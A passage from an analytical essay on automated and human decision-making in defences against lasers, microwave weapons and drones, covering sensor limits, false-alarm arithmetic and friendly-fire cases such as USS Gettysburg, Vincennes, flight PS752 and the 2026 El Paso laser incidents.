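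Finding the direction of the laser is harder than detecting it. Many sensors let light in through a small opening and work out the direction from which detector elements it reaches. *Freeform Mirror Design for Novel Laser Warning Receivers* (Wojtanowski, Jakubaszek and Zygmunt, 2020) reports that in one of the team's earlier sensors, light above 10,000 watts per square metre set off every element, whatever its direction. A 100-kilowatt beam on a patch 10 centimetres square delivers a thousand times that intensity. The target could therefore detect the attack but misjudge its direction or be unable to determine it. The paper describes a curved mirror designed to keep stray light out. In simulation, a sensor with this mirror measured direction to within about 0.15 degrees, or about 26 metres at a distance of ten kilometres.

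### Why a remote pilot is too slow

Suppose a small drone can survive three seconds of laser fire and its sensor takes half a second to confirm the beam. The warning takes about a quarter of a second to reach the pilot through a satellite 36,000 kilometres up, and the pilot's command takes as long to come back. If the pilot needs two seconds to understand the warning and choose a turn, the three seconds are over before the drone starts to move.

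Software on the drone could start the turn after little more than half a second. It might roll the drone so that the beam lands on a cooler part, release smoke, or dive behind a ridge. Diving behind a ridge is by far the best option, because a laser tracking the drone can follow it through a turn in open sky. Johnson and colleagues note that research on drone evasion has mostly dealt with missiles, so nobody has shown publicly how well evasion works against a laser.

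A person could still set limits before the flight, such as how low the drone may dive and which borders it must not cross. Like the doctrine statements on Aegis ships, these limits would define in advance what the system may do on its own. If the aluminium drone really has 31 seconds, its pilot has time to choose a response, so the case for automatic evasion depends on what the drone is made of.

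### Satellites

A satellite cannot take cover from a laser, and its camera is vulnerable because it is built to collect light. A laser can dazzle the camera temporarily or blind it permanently. In Sodders and Smith's *Focused on the Threat*, Major Neal Carter of the US Space Force explains that a laser on the ground can be more powerful, while one in orbit can get closer. Whether the damage is permanent depends on the distance and the length of exposure.

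Aerospace Corporation's *Non-Kinetic Physical Attack* (2023) describes two ways to protect the camera, a filter and a shutter. A filter blocks wavelengths that the camera doesn't use and needs no reaction, but it can't block a laser at a wavelength the camera is meant to see. A shutter blocks all light once it has closed, but detecting the light, deciding and moving the shutter take time, and a short pulse may do its damage first. Asking somebody on the ground to decide would add the radio link and the person's reaction time to that delay, so a shutter is of little use unless it is automatic.

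Britain is developing a sensor for satellites that would detect lasers and judge whether they are a threat. The UK government's *Critical UK satellites to be defended from laser threats* announced the project in October 2025, with about £500,000 of funding. A defence source told Janes that the sensor would register any laser light above a certain strength (Rozouvan, *UK's sensors will distinguish between ‘benign and hostile lasers' targeting satellites*). Some of that light will be harmless, because people also use lasers to measure satellites' orbits. A detector that treated each measurement as an attack would raise many false alarms.

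In September 2026 the Royal Air Force formed a squadron to act against threats to satellites, as the Ministry of Defence's *RAF launches first ever space squadron dedicated to defending Britain's satellites* (2026) reports. Two existing squadrons watch for threats and warn of them, and the new one will disrupt them, partly by electronic warfare. Britain also plans to spend £880 million over four years on space-based surveillance and space control, so the laser sensor is a very small part of the effort.

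### Microwave pulses

Microwaves can enter electronics through an antenna or gaps in the metal casing. They may only crash a computer, or they may destroy its circuits. A separate timer can automatically restart a computer that stops responding, but if the circuits have burned out, the system needs a spare.

The main protection is a closed metal enclosure with sealed joints and cable openings. The Aerospace Corporation points out that engineers generally can't add shielding to a satellite after launch, so they have to choose the level of protection years before an attack. Shielding also adds weight, which makes a satellite more expensive to launch.

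An antenna has the same weakness as a camera, since it has to let in the frequencies it is meant to receive. Engineers can put a limiter behind the antenna, a component that diverts excess power within billionths of a second. The limiter reacts to voltage alone, so it needs no software or decision. A strong enough pulse can still get past it or destroy it.

Microwave beams also spread out more than laser beams. This weakens them quickly with distance, which helps the target, but it lets one pulse reach several drones at once. A tight swarm that would overload a laser could therefore be an easy target for a microwave weapon.

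### If the alarm is false

Closing a shutter by mistake loses a few pictures. If those pictures are worth $1,000 and a blinded camera would cost $100 million, then by the rule used earlier for isolating computers, the shutter should close when there is more than about a one in 100,000 chance that the laser is dangerous. But with such a sensitive trigger, an enemy could use a weak, cheap laser to close the shutter every time the satellite passed over, which would have the same result as dazzling the camera. The satellite's operators might prefer to risk the camera in a crisis, when the pictures matter most, so they need to be able to change the threshold.

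Releasing smoke or turning away because of a false alarm also does fairly little harm. Mobility Engineering's *Laser Detection System Technology* describes warning sensors that can set off smoke screens automatically. A false alarm wastes a smoke charge, and an unnecessary turn wastes fuel and interrupts the mission, though a sudden dive near other aircraft could cause a collision.

Firing back automatically is far more dangerous. The light might come from a surveyor or a research station, or a sensor overwhelmed by the light might give the wrong direction. Even when the direction is right, Aerospace Corporation notes that a mobile laser may be outside the attacker's country. A missile fired in reply could kill people who had nothing to do with the attack and start a conflict with their government.

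Counterfire would also arrive too late to save the drone that detected the beam. At 1 kilometre per second, a missile takes ten seconds to reach a laser ten kilometres away, but a composite drone is lost after about three seconds. Counterfire can still protect other drones nearby, and waiting ten seconds for a person to approve it would probably mean losing only a few more of them.

Lasers are an exception, because a laser fired in reply arrives almost at once. Johnson and colleagues describe jammers the US Navy is developing to find an attacking laser and disrupt its aim. *Drone warfare in space* (Piesing, 2026) reports that the British startup Shield Space proposes swarms of up to 100 small autonomous satellites that would defend other satellites with lasers, for less than £100 million. Such a swarm could respond within the dwell time. But if it dazzled a foreign satellite that was only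 taking a measurement, the satellite's owner might reasonably see that as the first shot.

### Armour and numbers

Mirror coatings protected every drone in the simulation without anyone having to detect the attack. Johnson and colleagues say that the best coatings reflect up to 99.99 percent of the light, but only at the wavelength they are built for. An enemy with two kinds of laser could defeat a coating designed for one of them. A layer that burns away slowly depends less on the wavelength, but it only delays the damage, and it adds weight.

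Even a modest delay can help a swarm. If 30 drones take 100 seconds to cross the area a laser covers, and the laser needs three seconds to destroy each drone and two to aim at the next, it destroys 20 and ten get through. A coating that doubles the dwell time to six seconds cuts the losses to 12, so 18 get through, and it requires no warning sensor or fast decision.

Dispersal works for satellites as well. A GPS receiver needs signals from at least four of the many satellites in orbit, so losing one usually does little harm. Losing a country's only high-resolution spy satellite would do more harm, but replacing it with dozens of smaller ones takes years and may mean poorer pictures.

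For cheap drones and large satellite constellations, I would spend on coatings, shielding and extra units before automatic reactions, because these work even if the attack goes undetected and can't start a fight by mistake. Cameras and antennas are harder to protect this way because they have to stay open to light or radio signals, so they still need shutters and limiters that work automatically. An expensive composite drone flying alone also needs to be able to dodge without waiting for its pilot.

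## Do defensive lasers leave people more time to decide?

A defensive laser can deal with only one target at a time and needs several seconds to burn through each one. A crew facing one slow drone has plenty of time to decide, but against a swarm it may have less time than if it were firing missiles, because several missiles can be in the air at once.

### A laser engagement, step by step

An engagement usually starts when a radar or radio receiver detects something a few kilometres away. The laser turns towards the object and a camera takes over the tracking. The crew or the software identifies the object, and a person normally confirms the shot. The beam then has to stay on one part of the drone until that part fails. The American LOCUST laser aims at particular components, according to *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%* (Ryan, 2026). The crew checks that the drone is falling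 and turns to the next one.

A laser beam arrives at once, while an interceptor flying at 1 kilometre per second takes three seconds to cover 3 kilometres. If the laser needs four seconds to burn through, it saves no time on the first shot. But the crew can watch the damage happen and keep firing, so they don't have to reserve time for a second launch. If someone recognises the target as a friendly drone in the first second, they might also be able to switch the beam off before it does serious damage.

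### One drone or ten

Suppose several drones approach together from 3 kilometres away at 50 metres per second, which gives the crew 60 seconds. The laser must hold its beam on each drone for four seconds, then takes two seconds to aim at the next. If only one drone comes, a person can spend three seconds confirming the shot and the laser will still finish with 53 seconds to spare. With more drones, how the crew organises confirmation makes a large difference.

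| Arrangement | Drones stopped in 60 s |
|---|---|
| No confirmation | 10 |
| Three-second confirmation before each shot | 6 |
| Confirming the next drone while the beam burns the current one | 9 |
| One three-second confirmation for the whole group | 9 |
| No confirmation, but damp air doubles the burn time | 6 |
| Two lasers, each with a confirmation before every shot | 12 |

Confirmation slows the defence mainly because the laser has to wait while a person checks each drone. If the person checks the next drone while the laser burns the current one, only the first check delays the firing. The crew would need a second camera for this, because the laser's own camera is pointing at the drone it is burning. Approving the whole group at once stops just as many drones, but the laser would also destroy any friendly drone flying among the attackers.

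Bad weather can cause as much delay as the human check. Ryan notes that rain and moisture weaken the LOCUST beam, and no change to the approval process would make up for that. A second laser would, but it would add to the cost. The example also favours the laser, because a beam usually takes longer to burn through a target at 3 kilometres than at 500 metres.

### Lasers and microwave weapons in 2026

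LOCUST is a 20-kilowatt laser, and the US Army uses a vehicle-mounted version called the Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser. On 25 and 26 August 2026, soldiers on the Mexican border first used it to shoot down drones that the military linked to cartels. Within ten days they had destroyed 11 drones, Ryan reports. Officials said suspected drone activity in the area fell by about 75 percent, though they acknowledged that smugglers may have changed their routes. At roughly one drone a day, the crews rarely lacked time to check a target again.

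Other lasers are more powerful. In December 2025, Israel received its first operational Iron Beam, a laser of about 100 kilowatts meant to shoot down drones, rockets and mortar bombs. The US Navy has fitted the destroyer USS Preble with HELIOS, a laser of at least 60 kilowatts that has shot down drones in tests. Britain has ordered DragonFire, a laser of about 50 kilowatts, for its destroyers and plans to install the first in 2027. France used two much weaker lasers, of 2 kilowatts each, to guard the 2024 Paris Olympics, according to C4ISRNET (2026).

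High-power microwave weapons can disable several drones at once. In an August 2025 demonstration by the American company Epirus, its Leonidas weapon disabled 49 with one pulse. But the crew has to make one decision for everything in the beam. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who runs the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, said both lasers and microwaves had proved able to defeat drones. In DefenseScoop's *After back-to-back airspace blunders earlier this year, border task force shoots down*, he added that "we need to figure out how to use them successfully in an operational context."

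There is little public information about how automated these weapons are. All the lasers must track automatically, since nobody could hold a beam by hand on a small part of a moving drone. With LOCUST, a person presses the fire button, and the system then runs a series of checks and fires only if all of them pass. C4ISRNET quotes examples from Aaron Westman of AeroVironment, the manufacturer, such as whether the laser points away from protected zones and whether it is properly locked on. None of his examples concerns whether the target is hostile. The system can therefore block a person's decision to fire, which is the reverse of the usual human-on-the-loop arrangement, where a person can stop the machine.

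At least one newer system automates more. *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future* (Lopez, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on Golden Dome's June 2026 test, in which a system "autonomously cued, targeted and eliminated" incoming threats, including cruise missiles. Neither Hegseth nor the programme's generals said who approved the shots or how much of the work the lasers did. In July the Pentagon awarded agreements worth $86 million initially and up to $847 million in total to turn laser prototypes into production weapons against drones and cruise missiles, so these lasers are not yet standard equipment.

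A cruise missile travelling at 0.3 kilometres per second covers the last 5 kilometres in about 17 seconds. If a laser needed eight seconds to burn through it, a person would have about nine seconds to decide whether to fire. The laser could not stop two missiles arriving together, even if it fired without human approval.

### Hypersonic missiles

Lasers of this kind are of no practical use against a hypersonic glider, even if they fire automatically. At 2 kilometres per second, the glider crosses the last 5 kilometres in 2.5 seconds, less than the burn time assumed for a small drone. Its surface is built to survive intense heat, and a laser near the target would hit the nose, which has some of the strongest protection. If the beam did break the glider apart 2 kilometres away, the wreckage could still reach the target about a second later.

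A laser might do better against the rocket that launches the glider, because its fuel tank is thin and pressurised. In 2010 an American test aircraft carrying a laser of about a megawatt destroyed a ballistic missile while the missile's engine was burning. But such an aircraft has to fly close to the launch site, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme soon afterwards.

### The El Paso balloon

In January 2026 the Pentagon lent a LOCUST to the Department of Homeland Security for 30 days, according to Defense One (2026). The department's border agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), was to use it against smugglers' drones. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civilian flying, was still assessing the danger to aircraft. *El Paso flights resume after anti-drone laser testing* (Crellin, 2026) reports that the FAA planned to meet the Pentagon on 20 February. FAA officials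 had warned that they would have to close the airspace if they didn't get enough time and information to finish the assessment, according to New York Times reporting cited in *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example Of Drone Defense* (Altman, 2026).

Without waiting for the meeting, CBP staff fired the laser in early February near Fort Bliss, an army base beside El Paso, Texas. They took their target for a cartel's drone, but by most accounts it was a shiny Mylar party balloon.

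Late on 10 February the FAA announced that it was closing the airspace around El Paso for ten days, citing only "special security reasons". NOTUS's *'Mass Confusion'* draws on nearly 100 messages and emails from that night, in which airport managers contacted the FAA and the airport security agency but got no explanation. They called in extra police in case stranded passengers became angry. Medical flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away. The FAA reopened the airspace at seven the next morning, after less than eight hours.

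Accounts of what happened still conflict. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the government had dealt with a cartel drone, but NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) reports that the local member of Congress rejected his version. A US official told NPR that the object now appeared to be a balloon. DefenseScoop mentions several balloons, while Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) states that the laser hit nothing. ABC News could not establish whether the balloon or a second incident led the FAA to act (*FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser*, 2026).

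The agencies also disagreed about the law. A Pentagon nominee, Mark Ditlevson, told senators that there had been 14 months of coordination and that the military didn't need the FAA's approval. The FAA said the Pentagon had not supplied the data for a risk assessment. In a letter asking for an investigation, Senator Tammy Duckworth (2026) pointed out that the law Ditlevson relied on requires the two agencies to assess the risk to the airspace before the military acts. Both sides could be partly right, since the law could require a joint assessment without requiring the FAA's approval.

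### The border agency's own drone

About two weeks later, soldiers near Fort Hancock, some 50 miles from El Paso, used a LOCUST against a small drone that turned out to belong to CBP. *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) dates this to Wednesday 25 February, while AVweb's *Military Downs Customs and Border Protection Drone* puts it on Thursday evening. The agencies said in a joint statement that the "seemingly threatening" drone had been in military airspace, far from populated areas and commercial aircraft.

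CBP had not told the military it was flying there, so the soldiers treated the drone as unknown, according to a preliminary internal report described by the New York Times and cited in FLYING's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure*. The FAA barred most aircraft from flying below 18,000 feet over a small area until late June, but this did not affect commercial flights.

DefenseScoop's *Senators criticize agencies over dual counter-drone incidents in Texas* (2026) reports that, after a closed briefing on both incidents, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said coordination "fell far below what should have happened". Democrats agreed. Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments to investigate jointly, but no findings appear to be public.

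### What the crews needed to know

Nothing in the public accounts suggests that either crew was short of time. Neither object is known to have been attacking anyone. People made both decisions to fire, and a faster weapon would only have destroyed the same drone sooner.

A longer look might have shown one crew that the object was a balloon, which has no rotors and drifts with the wind. But even a long look might not have shown the other crew who owned the drone, because CBP and a smuggler could buy similar models. The soldiers could have found out by phoning CBP or checking a shared list of planned flights. Software could check such a list in a second, but only if every agency entered its flights.

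A drone's purpose is even harder to establish. When soldiers shot down the first three drones in August, Joint Task Force – Southern Border (2026) called them hostile because they directly supported activities that physically threatened American personnel. Mexico's Defence Ministry described commercial-style drones that migrant smugglers used to watch the authorities, according to Texas Public Radio's *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (2026). Both descriptions can be true, but they could lead to different decisions about whether to fire, and camera footage can't determine which one should guide that decision.

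The government improved coordination, and by September the military was in regular contact with the FAA about the laser, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* (2026). But the safety agreement the two agencies reached in April doesn't appear to settle who has the final say when the military, CBP and the FAA all have authority over the same airspace, according to C4ISRNET. A crew could still identify a drone correctly and then use up its 60 seconds finding out who may approve the shot.

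### Clearing the sky behind the target

A laser beam that misses its target keeps going. Altman reports that in October 2024 a test official at US Northern Command said the biggest concern was the beam's effect beyond the target, and raised the danger to aircraft, satellites and "hikers up on a hill".

By a rough calculation, a 20-kilowatt beam focused by a 20-centimetre mirror on a drone 3 kilometres away widens by about 7 centimetres per kilometre beyond the drone. Thirty kilometres past the drone, the beam is 2 metres across and, ignoring losses in the air, still about six times as intense as full sunlight. That is too weak to cut through a wing, but at the infrared wavelengths these weapons usually use, a pilot's eye would focus the beam onto the retina without the pilot seeing anything to look away from.

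In March 2026 the Pentagon and the FAA tested the border laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Testers fired it for up to eight seconds at the fuselage of a Boeing 767, at the weapon's maximum effective range, and found no structural damage. This is good evidence that a stray beam wouldn't break up an airliner, but it doesn't show that the beam is safe for pilots. The test also informed an analysis of aircrew eye safety, according to Army Technology. In April the FAA (2026) announced that, with proper controls, the laser did "not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". DefenseScoop asked both agencies for the text of their agreement, but neither provided it (*Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser*, 2026).

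A crew can't telephone air traffic control about every shot in a 60-second attack. Instead, officials can close an area to aircraft or tell controllers in advance, and engineers can program directions in which the laser will never fire. The laser also shuts itself off when it detects the signals that aircraft transmit. During the White Sands test it shut off unexpectedly, and the testers later realised that it had detected an airliner approaching Albuquerque, miles away. This safeguard suits automation because it works at machine speed and needs no judgement about intent. It wouldn't protect a balloon, or a drone that transmits no such signal.

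An automatic veto can also take up more firing time than a human check. If a passing airliner paused the laser for 20 seconds in the earlier example, the crew would stop seven drones instead of ten. An attacker could try to cause such a pause with a false aircraft signal. In wartime a commander might want to override the veto, and for that somebody would have to decide beforehand how much risk to airliners is acceptable.

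Satellites need a separate procedure because they don't signal to the laser that they are overhead. American military laser operators normally submit their location, planned times and firing directions to the Laser Clearinghouse, which compares them with satellite orbits and returns the periods when firing is allowed. That works well for a scheduled test but not for a drone that appears without notice. For a fixed site, the Clearinghouse could calculate the forbidden periods for the whole sky in advance, and the weapon could check them instantly. A low satellite crosses any one patch of sky within seconds, so software could often avoid it by targeting the drones in a different order, with little delay.

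## How often do fast defences fire at the wrong target?

When real attacks are rare, even a very accurate system will often pick the wrong target. Suppose software examines 10,000 tracks, ten of which are hostile. It catches 99 percent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. On average, it flags about ten hostile tracks and ten harmless ones, so about half of its targets are mistakes even though it classifies 99.9 percent of all tracks correctly.

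The chance that a flagged track is really hostile is

*p* = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of all tracks that are hostile, *s* is the share of hostile tracks the software catches, and *f* is the share of harmless tracks it wrongly flags. The result depends heavily on *b*:

| Hostile tracks among 10,000 | Hostile tracks flagged | Harmless tracks flagged | Chance that a flagged track is hostile |
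|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 10 | 91% |

With the same software, ten out of eleven alarms are therefore false in a quiet month, but only one in eleven is false in a heavy attack. To predict how many shots will be mistakes, a buyer needs to know how much harmless traffic there will be as well as the manufacturer's accuracy figure. The share of hostile tracks can also change within an hour, for example when an attack ends and the defender's own aircraft return. A crew that still expects missiles may then trust alarms that are now mostly false.

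### When does a second check help?

Suppose every flagged track goes through a second check, which confirms 99 percent of the hostile tracks and wrongly confirms 10 percent of the harmless ones. If its mistakes are independent of the first check's, the ten mistaken targets fall to one, and about 91 percent of the remaining targets are hostile.

If both checks rely on the same faulty data, the second might repeat the first one's mistake nine times out of ten. Nine mistaken targets would then remain, and only 52 percent of the targets would be hostile. The second check's accuracy on the tracks the first check got wrong matters more than its overall accuracy.

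Two officers reading the same screen are a weak check on each other if the screen is wrong. A radio call to the aircraft is a better check because it can work when the radar data is misleading. But each extra check takes time, and a crew that requires every check to agree will miss a few more real attacks.

### How sure does a crew need to be?

The rule for isolating a computer also applies to firing a missile. If *p* is the chance that the track is hostile, *A* the cost of shooting at something harmless, and *M* the cost of letting an attack through, firing is better when

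*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

Suppose that shooting down a friendly fighter does 1 unit of harm and letting a missile through does 9. The crew should fire at anything with more than a 10 percent chance of being a missile, so an alarm that is right half the time is enough to justify firing. If the object is either a missile or an airliner, and shooting down an airliner does 90 units of harm, the required chance rises to 91 percent.

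*M* should include only the extra harm from holding fire. If a last-ditch gun would still stop two out of three missiles, *M* falls from 9 to 3, and the required chance for the fighter rises from 10 to 25 percent. The crew may also be able to wait for better information and still have time to shoot. Waiting can be the best choice even when *p* is above the threshold, because a few more seconds might move *p* from 50 percent to 5 or 95.

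### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American fighters coming in to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The US Navy released a redacted report of its investigation a year later.

The Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser, was in charge of air defence for the carrier's group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It had rejoined three days earlier and took no part in planning the group's first air strikes on the Houthis, hours before the mistake. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" (colleagues challenging a doubtful decision) on the cruiser.

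The ship's systems for recognising friendly aircraft were also unreliable. Link 16, a radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, went down for about three hours that evening, Air Force Times reports. The identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sometimes displayed old replies or failed to match replies to tracks. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) repeats a second-hand figure of 11 breakdowns a day in the ship's identification systems. After a change of shift, the new operators didn't know that IFF was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025).

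An invented example shows why that mattered. Suppose a crew is tracking 20 friendly fighters and one missile, all unidentified, and the missile never replies to IFF. If the equipment misses only 2 percent of friendly replies, on average 0.4 fighters will seem silent, so a silent track has a 71 percent chance of being the missile. If the equipment misses half the replies, on average ten fighters will seem silent, and the chance falls to 9 percent. An operator who doesn't know about the fault will still treat a silent track as 71 percent likely to be the missile.

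The Houthis responded to the air strikes sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. The US carrier strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Commanders also reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defence, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain enough that he called his superiors to raise concerns.

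The crew then had to reduce the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. A radar plane overhead was also having radar trouble. The cruiser's operators thought all friendly aircraft had landed. They had labelled the two fighters "unknown" and then mistook them for Houthi cruise missiles.

The Gettysburg fired its two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. universal time. The first fighter's two crew members ejected just before the missile hit, and rescuers recovered both. The second fighter's crew accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The cruiser also targeted a third fighter but did not fire at it.

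At 11:25 a lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly symbols on the supposed missile. Somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the group's commander, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute, so only an almost immediate order could have protected the second fighter. The rest of the delay left the third fighter, and any others coming in to land, exposed to the same mistake.

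### What the people and the machines did

No published account suggests that Aegis fired on its own. The radar tracked the fighters, and the missiles flew towards the targets the crew had chosen. The machines failed mainly at identification, because faults in IFF and Link 16 kept the crew from getting information that should have identified the fighters as friendly.

People labelled the fighters as missiles, and the captain decided to fire. Investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given the information available to him, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. They also faulted the crew for trusting the accuracy of the ship's technology too much. Both criticisms seem fair. The captain had other evidence that the aircraft were friendly, but his team was missing information and didn't know how much.

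Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, ten months before the Navy released its report. He writes that the cruiser's missile system challenges a target by IFF before every launch and will not fire if it receives a valid friendly reply. He believes that a software fault held up some replies, so the system had no friendly reply to stop it from firing.

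According to Eyer, another operator recognised a fighter from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier also announced by radio that the aircraft was friendly, but not forcefully enough for the crew to notice. Eyer doesn't name his sources, and the published findings support his general account of faulty IFF and Link 16 better than they support these details. If he is right, at least two of the ship's seemingly independent checks depended on the same software.

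According to TWZ, Navy officials told reporters that the IFF fault existed "across the board" and that they had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident. A second Aegis ship could have had the same fault, so it might have been a poor check on the Gettysburg.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

As on the Gettysburg, people on the Vincennes decided to fire, but their computer correctly showed that the Iranian airliner was climbing. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats on 3 July 1988 when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew had about seven minutes between the take-off and the shoot-down.

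According to the Navy's investigation, an operator picked up a military IFF code, probably from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and attributed it to the airliner. The investigators thought the crew then misread the altitude data partly because they expected an attack.

The airliner didn't answer repeated radio warnings from the Vincennes and another American ship. Most of the warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive, and its pilots may not have realised that those on the civilian frequency were meant for them. The Vincennes's crew could easily have taken the silence as separate evidence of an attack, but it was good evidence only if a friendly pilot would have heard the warnings and known to reply.

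### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, 2020

Iran's Revolutionary Guards made a similar mistake on 8 January 2020. A few hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops, a short-range air defence unit near Tehran mistook a departing Ukrainian airliner for an incoming threat. It fired two missiles about 30 seconds apart, and all 176 people on board died.

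Iran's civil aviation authority said in its final report, published in March 2021, that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it properly, so its direction readings were off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner leaving the airport therefore appeared to be coming from a different direction. The operator reported the target, but the message didn't reach the command centre, and the operator fired without permission.

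This account explains the sequence of events but leaves much of the wider responsibility unclear. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, had its own forensic team examine the evidence. In June 2021 the team reported no evidence of a planned attack, but it blamed senior Iranian officials for decisions that put the flight at risk, including leaving the airspace open.

Closing the airspace would have removed the airliners and, by the earlier arithmetic, made any remaining track more likely to be hostile. Because normal flights were still leaving Tehran, nearly every aircraft near the airport was harmless, even on such a tense night.

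### Three American F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Kuwait's forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and announced an investigation (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026).

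Many people first suspected a Patriot battery, which was reasonable because Patriots had shot down a British and an American jet in 2003. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) used the incident to warn about AI in weapons and described a Patriot as the generally accepted cause.

But by then, the evidence pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter. People familiar with the case said ground fire was no longer the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Wall Street Journal's sources said one F/A-18 had fired three missiles as Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace, TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) reports. An unconfirmed video seems to show the two types of aircraft within visual range of each other.

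If these reports are correct, a pilot probably chose each target and pulled the trigger, which makes the case weak evidence against automated defences. A former F/A-18 pilot quoted in TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) said an accidental launch might account for one loss but not three. A controller on the ground could have misidentified the F-15Es as hostile and told the pilot so. Pilots can also misidentify aircraft by sight. In 1994 two American fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over Iraq for enemy ones and shot them down, killing 26 people.

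The United States and Kuwait do not appear to have published final findings. In June, *F-15E pilot downed over Iran had been shot down a month prior* (Naylor, 2026) attributed the losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18, citing current and former Air Force officials. But on 7 December, *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) still described an "apparent" case of friendly fire by Kuwaiti air defences.

Another American fighter had gone down near the Strait of Hormuz three days earlier. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, report that the preliminary explanation is "incorrect targeting" by a second American aircraft. The pilot survived. CENTCOM has not said whether the error lay with a person, a sensor or software.

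The Kuwait and Gettysburg cases also show that mistakes can cluster. Once a crew or pilot wrongly believes that an enemy is approaching, the next friendly aircraft may seem to confirm it. The Gettysburg's crew targeted three fighters within minutes, which was probably closer to one repeated mistake than three separate ones. A short automatic pause after the first shot could prevent such repeats, but during a real salvo it might let the second missile through.

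### Tower 22, January 2024

A crew that holds fire whenever it has doubts can also get people killed. Gopalaswamy and Dant blame a failure to tell the attacking drone from a returning friendly one for the deaths at Tower 22 in Jordan, where the attack also wounded more than 40 people.

That explanation is plausible but uncertain. Early reports quoted American officials who thought the defenders might have mistaken the attacking drone for the returning one, while later reports suggested that the attacking drone had flown too low for anyone to detect. A lower threshold for firing might have saved lives if the defenders saw the drone and thought it was friendly, but it would not have helped if they never saw it, in which case the outpost needed a better sensor.

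A lower threshold would also have put the friendly drone at risk. Losing a drone is much less serious than losing soldiers, so by the rule above the crew should have been willing to fire at a fairly low chance of attack. If a successful attack would do 99 times as much harm as a mistaken shot, the threshold is 1 percent, though that would be reckless near an airport.

### What could better data fusion have prevented?

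Data fusion, which combines reports from several sensors and other records into one track, might well have prevented the Gettysburg's mistake. The carrier was expecting the two fighters, so software could have compared the supposed missiles with the carrier's list of aircraft due to land. That list would have been a fairly independent check because it wouldn't have depended on the cruiser's IFF equipment.

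A feed from civilian air traffic control could similarly have shown the Iranian unit that an airliner was leaving Tehran. It would have been less helpful on the Vincennes, where the crew already had data showing the aircraft climbing. That crew needed a clearer display, because the ship's large screens didn't show altitude and operators had to work out the trend from small numerical displays.

Fusion can also create or spread errors. In the Iranian case, poor software might have registered the airliner as two aircraft and reported the second, a nonexistent intruder, to every air defence unit around Tehran. Good software might have exposed the launcher's alignment error by flagging that no other radar showed an aircraft where the launcher reported one.

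Something similar may have happened on the Vincennes. The ship shared its radar picture with the frigate USS Sides, and when the system merged the two ships' tracks, the airliner's track number changed. The system later gave the old number to an American military aircraft that was descending far away. Some analyses suggest that the Vincennes's crew asked about the old number and were given the military aircraft's altitude. If so, combining the data helped make a climbing airliner look like an attacker.

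At Tower 22, fusion software that had only the friendly drone's schedule might have mistaken the attacking drone for the friendly one and labelled it safe. If the software had received live position reports from the friendly drone, it could have shown that a second object was approaching, provided that a sensor had detected the attacker.

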